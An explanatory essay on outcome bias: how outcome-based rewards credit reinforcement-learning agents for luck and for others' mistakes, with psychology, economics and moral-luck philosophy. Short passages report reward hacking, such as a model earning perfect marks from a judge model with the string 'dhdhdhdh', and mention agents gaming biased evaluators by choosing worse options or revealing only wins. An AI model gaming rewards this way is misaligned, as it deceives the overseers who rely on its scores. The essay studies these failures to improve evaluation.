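# Outcome bias in reward signals: crediting agents for luck and for others' mistakes

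## What does it mean to be rewarded for luck or for another's mistake?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it tries and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In many systems the score depends only on the outcome. But the outcome also depends on things other than the program's choices, so the program can be rewarded for something it did badly.

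Suppose a program that is learning chess by playing leaves its queen where the opponent can capture it without losing a piece in return. The opponent overlooks the capture, the program wins, and the training procedure credits +1 to every move the program made, including the one that exposed the queen. The program is now slightly more likely to leave its queen exposed in similar positions.

The program in this story is the agent. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that it uses to choose an action in a given situation. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and the return is the total reward after an action or over a whole run, sometimes with later rewards discounted (counted for less). Here the reward is zero until the game ends and +1 for the win, so the return is +1 for the opening move, the blunder and checkmate. Credit assignment means working out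 how much each action, or each agent if there are several, contributed to the return, and giving every move the same +1 does very little of that.

Serious systems have used exactly this scheme. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe AlphaGo, the program that beat the European Go champion by five games to none. One of its components was a policy network that played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of zero before the end of the game, then +1 for winning and −1 for losing. After each game the training procedure went through the moves and changed the network's weights ρ according to

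change in ρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

where p(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to move a in position s, and z is the final result for the player who moved. The derivative is the direction in which to shift the weights to make that move more probable. Multiplying by +1 keeps the direction and multiplying by −1 reverses it. The quality of the individual move appears nowhere in the formula. Silver and colleagues put the length of a game of Go at about 150 moves, so one fact, who won, pushes some seventy-five decisions on each side up or down together. The network nevertheless went on to win more than 80% of its games against the version that had only learned to imitate human players. Crude credit, then, does not prevent learning, though whether the undeserved part of it cancels out is a separate question.

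### Good decisions and good results

Investors and gamblers have long known about this problem. In *More Than You Know*, Mauboussin repeats a story from the baseball executive Paul DePodesta, who was playing blackjack in Las Vegas when the player beside him, holding seventeen, asked for another card. The dealer turned over a four, making twenty-one, and said, "Nice hit." Any total above twenty-one loses immediately, and nine of the thirteen ranks, about 69% of the cards, would have put the player over.

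Mauboussin sorts such cases with a table by Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker, who write on decision making. They named its cells, and the blackjack hands serve as examples for them.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved success: the player stays on seventeen and the dealer goes over twenty-one | Bad break: the player stays on seventeen and the dealer reaches twenty |
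| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: the player takes a card on seventeen and draws a four | Poetic justice: the player takes a card on seventeen and draws a king |

The rows differ in ex ante value, the expected result of an action given what the agent could have known when choosing it. It is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. One of Mauboussin's examples is a stock with a 75% chance of rising 1% and a 25% chance of falling 10%. Its expected change is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10, or −1.75%. Someone who keeps buying such stocks will gain three times out of four but lose money overall. In the reverse case, someone buys ten options at $1 each. Nine expire worthless and the tenth rises to $25, so 90% of the options fail but the buyer makes a $15 profit. Counting successes therefore can't replace calculating ex ante value, because it leaves out the size of the wins and losses.

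The same calculation works for the queen. Suppose that opponents of this strength spot a free queen nine times in ten, and that the program loses whenever they do and wins otherwise. Leaving the queen undefended is then worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8. Suppose also that the policy's moves in that position lead to as many wins as losses, so their average value is zero. A move's advantage is how much better it is in expectation than the policy's average action in the same situation. Here the advantage is −0.8, but the training procedure credited the move with +1.

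Against worse opponents, who miss the queen six times in ten, the same move is worth +0.2 and is a good decision. The odds for the seventeen at blackjack can't change in this way because they depend on the deck. The ex ante value of a move in a game depends on the opponent, so a program that has only played careless opponents has learned what its moves are worth against them.

### Where undeserved credit comes from

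Pure chance is the simplest source of unearned reward. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) imagine two people who each pick numbers for a fair lottery, and one of them wins a million dollars. Both choices had the same expected reward, and the winner's money came from the draw.

An agent can also be rewarded because an opponent made a mistake, such as leaving a queen undefended, or because a teammate did good work. *FC-SWE* (2026) concerns agents that repair software and try again when the tests reject their first patch. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, the results are 0 and 1. If a trainer gave the final result to every attempt, both would receive 1, and the rejected patch would get full credit for a fix made by a later run of the same model. The same would happen with two separate agents. *FC-SWE* avoids this by giving each attempt its own result. A teammate's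 error can also bring an agent credit when two mistakes cancel. For example, if one agent orders twice the right quantity and another halves the order by accident, the warehouse receives what it needed.

The last source is the grader. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel about a language model that learned mathematics from the marks of another language model acting as judge. The marks suddenly jumped to perfect. The solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that had not appeared in the judge's training and to which it gave 100%. That was a false positive, a wrong or badly made answer that the grader marks as good. The judge was serving as a reward model, a trained model that predicts the score a human or other judge would give. The alternative, which can also be wrong, is a verifier, often an ordinary program, that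 checks whether a final answer is correct. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training language models, gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples.

Averaging over many trials removes the effect of chance, but it may not remove the effect of the other sources. A lottery draw is independent of the ticket, so over enough draws every set of numbers has the same average return. An opponent's blind spot, a colleague's habit of cleaning up or a judge's weakness for a certain string can recur whenever the agent does the thing that triggers it. If an opponent never notices that it can take an undefended queen, a million games will give a very precise estimate of how well the agent does against that opponent, rather than how well it plays.

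Even within one agent's run, useless actions can also get credit for a success. *TrajEvolve* (2026) describes a household agent that has to find a knife, clean it and put it in its place. The agent spends its first four actions on two drawers that have nothing to do with the task. Replaying the run without those actions still reaches the goal, but a reward based only on the result does not distinguish them from the steps that mattered. Karpathy criticizes reinforcement learning for the same reason, that it reinforces every wrong turn on the way to a right answer along with the rest. The problem gets worse in longer runs, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats it as the central bottleneck of such training.

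All of these sources can produce undeserved blame too. In a 1662 passage quoted in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), the theologian Antoine Arnauld complained that people censure someone who acted wisely for harm that came about "through chance or through malicious opposition". Agents that call software tools can be blamed in a similar way. Trainers often run several attempts at the same question and subtract a baseline, a reference value such as the group's average score, from each attempt's score before updating the policy. If two attempts in eight succeed, the average is 0.25, and in the simplest version every action in a failed attempt then gets a score of −0.25. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes the effect on an agent whose tool call fails, who retries successfully, and who still gets the final answer wrong. The successful retry receives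 the same penalty as the failed call, and each further retry adds another penalised action. Because retries are more common in runs that end badly, training heavily penalises a useful habit.

Failed reasoning has the same problem. *InT* (2026) located the first mistake in each incorrect solution and found that more than 60% came after the fiftieth step. In most of these solutions, penalizing the whole attempt therefore also penalizes at least fifty correct steps.

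### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

One response is to use process-based supervision, which rewards the steps or reasoning that led to a result, instead of outcome-based supervision, which rewards only the final result of a run. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first full comparison of the two approaches on a language task.

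One of their problems shows the difference. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model correctly multiplied three by two to get six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got the correct answer, 12.

Outcome-based supervision treats this solution as correct because 12 matches the reference answer. For process-based supervision, Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to find the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. The first line of the mask solution is therefore correct and the second incorrect, even though the second multiplies correctly and reaches the right number. They chose the example because it was bad, so it illustrates what a final-answer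 check can miss but doesn't show how often that happens. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a later comparison of the two approaches, calls such false positives the main weakness of final-answer checking.

Whether a reward is outcome-based depends on what the score is based on, not on how often the agent gets one. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model that scores a solution after every step but is still outcome-based, because the training label for each step was whether the whole solution ended in the right answer.

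Outcome-based supervision is simple to automate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers used fixed rules to check final answers to mathematics problems and ran programs against test cases, with a second reward of equal weight for enclosing the reasoning between designated tags. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to grade results or steps, because they had seen such models fall to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well. An equality check is hard to game, but it checks nothing except the answer. Karpathy gave Patel another reason for rewarding only outcomes, which is that there is no obvious automatic way to decide how much credit a partial solution deserves.

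### A judge's error and a designer's choice

Outcome-based reward is still not the same thing as outcome bias. Outcome bias is the error of judging a decision's quality by its result when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knows about the decision. Baron and Hershey found that people make this error even when they are given the odds, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) tested this again with 692 participants. Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know a result overestimate how likely it was beforehand. A spectator at the blackjack table who remembers that nine ranks in thirteen would have lost, but still admires the hit because it won, shows outcome bias without hindsight bias.

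The condition in the definition matters because, as Baron and Hershey allow, results are proper evidence when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. This is why a space-shuttle accident justifies an inquiry. Results also help someone who does not know the odds. Someone drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck can learn how many are red, but draws from an ordinary deck, with each card replaced, add nothing because the odds are already known.

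A chess program at the start of training is in the same position as the person with the unfamiliar deck. It has to learn from results that leaving a queen undefended loses games. Giving +1 to a single blunder is therefore not yet outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense. The error returns if the policy that emerges after many games still favors the bad move, either because the results it was trained on were unrepresentative or because somebody else's mistakes kept causing the move to be rewarded.

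So whether to use outcome-based reward should depend on the task. Uesato and colleagues recommend it where success can be measured reliably and completely. Their example is computer chip layout, where power consumption and area cover much of what the designer wants, and judging each step would take detailed expert knowledge. Reported user satisfaction is a much worse measure, since an assistant can raise it by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

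A grader who scores individual steps can still be biased. The annotators who marked the face-mask solutions had the reference solution, and Karpathy describes laboratories that show a model judge the right answer along with a partial solution. This is mostly harmless in school arithmetic, because the answer helps the grader tell whether a step is sound. But with a gamble or a risky operation, a grader who knows the outcome can mark down a sensible step because it happened to turn out badly.

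## Do people reward results instead of good decisions?

In most experiments people do reward results, at least in part, even when they know the odds the decision maker faced. In the best-known example, Baron and Hershey told their subjects about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have this operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

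The subjects rated the physician's decision on a seven-point scale, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would have been inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the thinking that went into the decision. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the surgery, operating offers a 92% chance of fifteen more years, an average of 13.8, compared with ten years with pain. Someone who dreads an early death might still refuse, and Baron and Hershey chose the 8% risk of death because a pilot test suggested that it would make the decision look difficult. The result of the operation doesn't change any of these numbers, so subjects could have judged the decision without knowing it.

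It did change the ratings. The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania each rated fifteen medical decisions, including seven pairs that differed only in the result. They rated the successes 0.70 points higher on average, but the two ratings were equal in 46.4% of the comparisons, while the success scored higher in 44.3% and the failure in 9.3%. Many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably hid part of the effect.

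Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored it, but all four had rated successes higher than failures on average.

### When a result is evidence

To separate this bias from the proper use of results as evidence, Baron and Hershey divided information about the possible results and their probabilities into three classes. Only the decision maker has actor information, only the person who evaluates the decision afterwards has judge information, and both have joint information. The result is judge information, because the decision maker could not have had it in time. It helps the judge evaluate a single decision only if it reveals some actor information.

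An older experiment on nurses, which Baron and Hershey discuss, shows how that can happen. The nurses read about a colleague who left a bed rail down, and in some versions the patient fell out. A fall suggests that the patient may have been restless or confused, which the colleague could have seen at the bedside but the nurses reading the story could not. It may therefore be reasonable to think worse of the colleague after a fall.

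The bypass story is meant to rule this inference out. The decision-maker and the person judging the decision both know the 8% death rate, and the story gives the decision-maker no private knowledge that the result could reveal. Baron and Hershey also asked about the quality of the thinking rather than about blame, because there can be good reasons to punish people more when the consequences are worse.

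Subjects may have disbelieved the story and suspected that the physician knew something about this particular patient. In the surgery cases, the gap shrank from 0.80 to 0.48 when the patient made the decision instead of the physician, but it did not disappear. Baron and Hershey then tested gambles on a fair roulette wheel, which ruled out hidden medical knowledge. In one of them, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The wheel's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

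In their last experiment, the person who lost was the better decision maker. The 111 subjects, all from a class on decision making, imagined that another student would choose a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. The ordinary deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the mystery deck had them in unknown proportions. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck and won, then switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another, the student made the same choices and lost both times.

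Switching after the win was a mistake, because the red card was evidence for staying with the mystery deck. Switching after a black card was right. Yet of the 29 subjects who read about the mistaken switch and the two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the correct switch and the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

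Baron and Hershey suggest several explanations. Bad results often follow from bad decisions, so people may apply a useful rule where it no longer holds. A death may also draw attention to the arguments against operating. They asked subjects how much various arguments mattered, and found support for this second explanation in some kinds of decision but not others. Some people also seem to treat luck as a personal trait. One subject said that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

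### A larger replication

Twenty students are a small sample, and they saw both versions of each story. The 692-person replication in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* fixed both problems. Each online participant read one version of the bypass story, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer four questions about the story, including one about the death rate.

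The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The patient's scored 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, both large by the standards of psychology. The original experiment gave 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases, but the figures are hard to compare because the original subjects rated both versions. The replication also used only the bypass story, which may have produced an unusually strong effect.

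Opinions about whether results should count changed more between the original experiment and the replication than the ratings did. Seven of the eight students asked in the original thought they should not consider the outcome, whereas most of the online participants in the replication thought they should. The only 44 people in the replication who leaned towards ignoring the outcome still rated successes higher, with a d of 0.64, though with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. This minority failed to follow their own standard. The rest may have a different standard, or may have understood "evaluating the decision" to include how it turned out, and the ratings alone don't show which.

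Neither experiment included a group that learned no result, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from praise for success and how much from criticism of failure.

### Paying for luck

Outcome bias is harder to explain as a misunderstanding when it appears in experiments with real money. *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) uses a game in which an agent's effort benefits a principal. The principal starts with one winning number on a die and wins $6 if the die lands on a winning number. The agent can buy the principal up to four more numbers at 50 cents each. Each one adds one sixth to the chance of winning, so it is worth $1 to the principal on average, twice what the agent pays.

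The principal sees exactly how many numbers the agent bought and can then pay to reduce the agent's earnings, at 25 cents per dollar. The principal therefore learns nothing about the agent's effort from the roll. Baron and Hershey would call that effort joint information, meaning that both parties know it.

Principals punished agents for low effort, but also for bad luck. At the same level of effort, a win reduced the punishment by 67 cents on average, while each extra number the agent bought reduced it by 36 cents. Winning the roll therefore reduced the punishment nearly as much as buying two more numbers. When other principals decided before seeing the roll, each number bought reduced the punishment by 57 cents. The difference between 57 and 36 cents falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that principals who attend to luck attend less to effort.

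Misdirected punishment also tended to reduce agents' effort the next time. On average, a dollar of punishment after full effort lowered the agent's next purchase by 0.19 numbers, while a dollar after anything less raised it by 0.12 numbers.

In one of the two remedies that Brownback and Kuhn tried, principals could avoid being swayed by the result by not looking at the roll until they had decided on the punishment. Waiting lost them nothing, because they would learn the result at the end of the round anyway. About 90% looked when looking was free, and 30% looked when it cost 25 cents. Having the choice did not make them give more weight to effort. Each number that the agent bought reduced the punishment by only 7 cents in this version.

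The other remedy gave the decision to outsiders who had no money at stake on the die roll. Relative to how strongly each group responded to effort, the outsiders were as biased as the principals. This counts against the idea that people punish only because they are disappointed at losing $6.

The agents seemed to understand the bias better than the principals did. When they could choose whether to show the principal the roll before the punishment, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. Almost two thirds were willing to pay to show a win, and revealing a win did lead to lower punishment. An evaluator with this bias can therefore reward people for choosing what to reveal, as well as for being lucky.

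Luck also affected opinions about the agents' character. Brownback and Kuhn showed another group one round of play, including the agent's effort, and paid them for accurately guessing that agent's average effort over all thirteen rounds. These participants guessed slightly higher, by about 0.16 numbers, when the die had come up well, even though the roll contained no information about the agent's other rounds.

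In an experiment cited in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, investment results also affected people's trust in financial agents, even though chance determined those results.

### What should count towards pay?

Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, developed the informativeness principle, a rule for deciding which results belong in a pay contract. In the words of an article in The Conversation about luck in football, employers should reward imperfect signals of performance "to the extent that they are likely to signal performance". A result therefore belongs in the contract if it adds information about what the worker did, beyond what the employer already knows from other signals.

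The condition has a simple mathematical form. Let e be the worker's effort, s a signal that the employer observes, and r the result. The result adds nothing if

P(r, s | e) = P(r | s) × P(s | e)

On the right-hand side, the probability of the result r depends only on the signal s, so an employer who knows s learns nothing more about effort from r.

In the die game, an agent who buys four extra numbers gives the principal a 5/6 chance of winning, and one who buys none gives a 1/6 chance. A win is therefore five times as likely after full effort as after none. If the principal could see only the roll, rewarding wins would make sense, even though some of the reward would go to lazy agents who got lucky. But when the principal sees how many numbers the agent bought, s is the same as e, and the roll should not affect the decision.

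Pay for luck doesn't always break the principle, because employers who can't observe effort have to accept some of it to give any incentive at all. That reason doesn't apply when they can observe effort. Brownback and Kuhn cite Holmström's 1979 result that paying for outcomes in this situation shares risk badly and weakens the incentive to work hard. Their principals could observe effort and still rewarded luck, which is about as clear a violation of the principle as possible. The physician's evaluators made the same mistake in their ratings, since they already knew the relevant odds.

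*Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) tests for outcome bias outside the laboratory, using football shots that hit the goal frame. Of these, 10,679 bounced away and 2,387 went in. The study compared scoring shots with non-scoring shots taken from within 45 centimetres of the same place. A few centimetres at the post determined whether a shot scored, and the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked, reported no significant difference in average performance between the two groups of players.

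Players whose shots went in still got higher ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match. The effect was stronger when the goal decided the match and when the player was up and coming rather than established.

The playing time is better evidence of a mistake than the ratings are. A journalist's match rating may partly record what happened, including the goal. A coach choosing the next team needs to predict who will play well, and a lucky bounce should hardly change that prediction. Gauriot and Page found that neither better play after the goal nor better expected play in the next match explained the extra minutes. A ball that goes in off the post is poor evidence of any player's ability, even a newcomer's, though coaches may reasonably learn more from one match about a newcomer than about an established player.

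Early luck can also lead to later rewards. The article in The Conversation describes young Dutch researchers who narrowly qualified for a postdoctoral grant. They were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed out, although they had not published more in the following years. Later funders may have taken the grant as proof of quality. But the money and the position could also have helped their careers in other ways, so this case is weaker evidence of outcome bias than the goalpost example.

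People sometimes overrate a result because they don't consider how often chance alone would produce it. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, studied this with 1,387 people in China and the United States. One of their scenarios was predicting the sex of an unborn child, where guessing succeeds about half the time. Someone with no skill who guesses for 200 families will be right about 100 times.

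Many participants underestimated how often a guesser would be right. Hong and Henrich found that even participants who got the figure right often failed to use it as a baseline for judging an expert's record. A success rate of 50% is no evidence of expertise if someone with no expertise would do equally well. The principals with the die made a different mistake. They knew how much effort the agent had made and still let luck count, whereas people who neglect chance misjudge how much they can learn from the result.

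### Paying people relative to their peers

If luck affects everyone in a group, an employer can remove much of it by comparing them. Suppose that two salespeople work in the same market. The sales of the first are

x₁ = e₁ + m + n₁

where e₁ is the contribution of that person's own work, m is the state of the market and n₁ is private luck, such as a large customer who happens to call. The sales of the second are x₂ = e₂ + m + n₂. If the employer pays the first person according to the difference, the market cancels out:

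x₁ − x₂ = e₁ − e₂ + n₁ − n₂

This follows from the informativeness principle. The second person's sales help us judge the first person because they are evidence of what the market was like. In training, a group-average baseline similarly adjusts for question difficulty, because a hard question lowers every score in the group.

Basing pay on the difference between a person's sales and a rival's removes the luck they share but adds the rival's private luck. If private luck has the same variance for both people and is independent of the market, the variance due to luck is Var(m) + Var(n) for one's own sales and 2 × Var(n) for the difference. The comparison therefore reduces the noise only if the market varies more than private luck does. This matters less with a larger peer group, since the private luck of many colleagues tends to average out.

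The term −e₂ is more troublesome. If the second salesperson forgets to renew a contract and loses $10,000 in sales, the first looks $10,000 better without having done anything. Averaging over a large group dilutes one colleague's mistake, but not a fault the whole group shares. If nobody else in the office ever returns customers' calls, an ordinary salesperson will look excellent every month, and more months of data will not change that. The scheme also pays salespeople as much for lowering a rival's sales by $10,000 as for raising their own by that amount, so it can make sabotage worthwhile.

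Despite this drawback, comparing people with their peers would correct some common errors. Brownback and Kuhn review evidence that companies are more likely to punish competent but unlucky chief executives for market shocks than incompetent but lucky ones, and that outside economic conditions affect whether voters re-elect politicians. They also describe an experiment in which groups blamed their leaders for poor results when the experimenters had randomly given those leaders harder tasks. In each case, the results of others who faced the same conditions would have been useful evidence.

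### A bonus that favors the worse option

Besides giving people rewards they didn't earn, outcome bias can change what they choose. Suppose an agent picks one of two options for a principal, and three states of the world are equally likely.

| State | Option A pays | Option B pays | Better afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 20 | B |
| 2 | 21 | 30 | B |
| 3 | 31 | 10 | A |

Option A pays 11, 21 or 31 with equal probability, and option B pays 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability. A first-order stochastically dominates B, which means that A is at least as likely as B to pay at least any given amount, and more likely for some amounts. For example, the chance of receiving at least 21 is two in three with A and one in three with B. Any principal who prefers more money to less should want the agent to choose A, which also has the higher average, 21 against 20.

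In hindsight, though, B looks like the right choice two times out of three. If the principal gives a bonus whenever the chosen option turns out better than the other one, the agent has a two-in-three chance of the bonus with B and a one-in-three chance with A, so the bonus gives the agent a reason to choose the worse option.

Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, tested whether people give bonuses in this way. Principals saw which lottery the agent had chosen and which state had occurred. They tended to reward the choice that had paid more, which gave agents an incentive to choose the dominated lottery.

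The bias doesn't have to be strong for this to happen. In a later design and analysis plan, Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, sets out a model with a number λ between 0 and 1 for the strength of the principal's outcome bias. If the principal values money in proportion to its amount, the model has the principal reward a choice of A when

λ × (what A paid − what B would have paid) + (1 − λ) × (average of A − average of B) ≥ 0

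The λ term is the comparison made with hindsight, and the 1 − λ term is the difference in ex ante value. In states 1 and 2 of the example, A yields 9 less than B, but its average is 1 higher. The condition becomes −9λ + (1 − λ) ≥ 0, which holds only if λ is at most 0.1. A principal who gives hindsight more than a tenth of the weight will therefore reward A only in state 3 and B in states 1 and 2.

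Loewenfeld's plan uses larger sums. In one pair, the better lottery pays £19.98, £10.76 or £1.54, depending on the state, and the worse one pays £1.09, £19.53 or £10.31 in the same three states. With these amounts, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 5%. The bonus is £10, and if the principal withholds it from the agent, it goes to another agent chosen at random, so principals can't save money by withholding it.

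The plan also includes the same lotteries with their payoffs matched differently across the states. In the small example, B could pay 30, 10 and 20 in states 1, 2 and 3 instead of 20, 30 and 10. Each option would still have the same chance of each payoff, but A would pay more in two states out of three, so the biased bonus would favor A. A principal who cared only about the options' value before the state is known would treat the two arrangements alike.

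The problem remains when the choice is repeated. Over 10,000 rounds, A would pay the principal about 10,000 more than B, so someone who added up the money would very probably see that A is better. Someone who counted bonuses would find about 3,333 for A and 6,667 for B. Chance averages out in both totals, but a count of bonuses, like any count of successes, leaves out the amounts. Training with the bonuses as the reward would move the policy towards B.

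Most of the human agents in Loewenfeld's first experiment expected the bonuses to favor the dominated lottery, yet they usually chose the dominant one. Only strategically sophisticated agents tended to choose the dominated lottery when they believed it would earn them more. Loewenfeld describes the majority's behavior as an apparent failure of strategic reasoning. Another possible reason is that they wanted to benefit the principal, and the later plan includes a question to agents about this motive. Either way, the harm is likely to be greatest where the agents are shrewd and their evaluators are not. Loewenfeld's examples of sophisticated agents are politicians, chief executives and fund managers.

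### When people look past the result

An average effect can hide large differences between people. Loewenfeld estimated that most principals either judged entirely by the result or ignored it. Principals who scored lower on cognitive sophistication tended to be more biased. Almost half of the comparisons in Baron and Hershey's first experiment also showed no difference between success and failure, although memory explains some of those ties.

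The influence of results also depends on the setting. Among the earlier experiments that Brownback and Kuhn review, one found that results influenced people less when they could compare an agent's intentions with those of others, and another found that only intentions mattered. Results also had less influence as it became more expensive to reward or punish. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* cites work in which drawing attention to the decision makers' intentions before the evaluation reduced the bias. These findings suggest that people can discount luck when something prompts them to think about the choice itself. Telling them the odds, as in the bypass story, is not enough for most of them.

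Evaluators may also weigh results differently depending on whom they are judging. Brownback and Kuhn cite evidence that primary-care doctors draw different conclusions about the skill of male and female specialists from the same outcome. *Gender Criteria Gap in Evaluation* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2026) uses laboratory experiments to test whether people apply different criteria to male and female leaders. If they do, a male and a female leader who make the same decision and have the same luck could receive different rewards.

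## Is it ever right to credit an agent for a lucky result?

Brownback and Kuhn's principals punished agents for an unlucky roll of the die, which is easy to call a mistake. Moral judgments that depend on luck are harder to dismiss. A drunk driver who kills a child seems more blameworthy than one who drives just as badly down an empty street, and philosophers disagree about whether that reaction is also a mistake.

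The two drivers are an example of moral luck, in which someone's praise or blame depends on factors outside their control. Bernard Williams began the modern debate in 1976 with a paper about a painter, modelled on Gauguin, who leaves his family to devote himself to art. The painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed, but Williams argued that how his talent develops will determine his most basic feelings about the decision afterwards. Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, which began as a reply to Williams, objects that these feelings need not be moral, because success may change how the painter feels without allowing him to justify himself to other people.

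Nagel's own examples are closer to ordinary blame. Suppose a truck driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the truck can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he has only minor negligence to regret. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs out. A faultless driver who kills a child will also feel terrible, a feeling Williams called agent-regret, but he has nothing to reproach himself with.

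Judging the two negligent drivers differently conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Moral Luck*, calls the Control Principle. Under this principle, people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. Nagel thinks that applying it consistently would undermine far more than our reactions to accidents, because luck affects people's temperament (constitutive luck), the earlier causes of their choices (causal luck), how their actions turn out (resultant luck) and the moral tests they face (circumstantial luck). For example, a man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if he had moved to Argentina in 1930.

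Resultant luck is the moral counterpart of a lucky draw at blackjack, and it can bring praise as well as blame. Nagel thinks the Decembrists, who led troops in a revolt against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had established a constitutional regime, but because they failed, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments their troops suffered. He also suggests that blame for negligence is roughly the agent's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This can't be exactly right, because a drunk driver who hurts nobody would then deserve no blame at all. Nagel recognizes that the rule also doesn't fit the Decembrists, because a different result could have turned blame into praise.

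### When the luck is another person's act

*Interpersonal Moral Luck and Normative Entanglement* (Story, 2019) uses the term "interpersonal moral luck" for cases in which a person's blame depends on what other people choose to do. Robin agrees to help with a bank robbery by leaving a car near the bank, then goes to the countryside, where nobody can reach her. If the others go through with the plan, she shares responsibility for a robbery. If they change their minds, there is no robbery, though she is still to blame for having joined the plan. Nobody can explain this difference without treating the others' choices as actions that are themselves open to moral judgment. In the case of the child who runs into the road, by contrast, a judge could treat the child's movement as a mere event and still understand why the driver is unlucky.

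By this test, an opponent's blunder in a game is usually ordinary resultant luck, because it explains the win equally well whether the opponent was careless, tired or a badly written program. A teammate's repair of a shared project is more like the robbery. The repair is part of what the team did, so everyone on the team may deserve some praise for the finished work, though the repair doesn't improve the decision that made it necessary.

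In another of Story's cases, Marianne brings Willoughby, whom she knows to be a bit of a scoundrel, to a party at her friend Elinor's house, and he steals some electronics. Story thinks Marianne is more blameworthy than she would have been if he had behaved. Someone could reply that the theft only gives Elinor evidence of how careless Marianne was. Story rejects this because guests have an obligation to use a host's hospitality in a way that doesn't result in harm to the host. But that obligation depends on results, so anyone who doubts that results affect blame has reason to doubt the obligation too.

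Story also assumes that people can share responsibility for one another's actions, which is controversial. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". Blomberg accepts that one person can't be blameworthy directly because of another person's bad attitudes, but this leaves open whether their blameworthiness can depend on what the other person does.

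Interpersonal luck can improve someone's standing too. In one of Story's examples, a person promises a friend that a third person will do something generous, beyond what duty requires, without asking the third person first. If the third person happens to do it, the promise is kept, and Story thinks the promiser's moral status is better as a result. But the promise was equally rash either way, because the third person's choice affected only whether it was kept.

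### What a result can change

Some philosophers think that results change what people deserve. Nagel's best argument for this is that people can predict the moral verdict before they know the result. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. The judgment therefore isn't just a passing emotion caused by bad news. But this doesn't show that the judgment is about the quality of the parent's decision. Someone who buys a lottery ticket also knows in advance that they will be rich if it wins, but winning doesn't make buying the ticket a better decision.

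People who believe that luck affects blame can still sometimes blame unlucky people less than they deserve. Hartman's *Moral Luck and the Imperfect Duty to Spare Blame* argues that luck can increase the blame a person deserves, but that we have a duty to withhold deserved blame at least sometimes, partly because everyone is subject to luck.

The opposite position is that these reactions are errors. Immanuel Kant held that a good will keeps its full value even if it achieves nothing. The philosopher Matthew Talbert argues that outcomes cannot make someone blameworthy, whatever the person's causal connection to them. Nagel quotes Adam Smith's observation that people accept this rule in the abstract but rarely follow it in particular cases.

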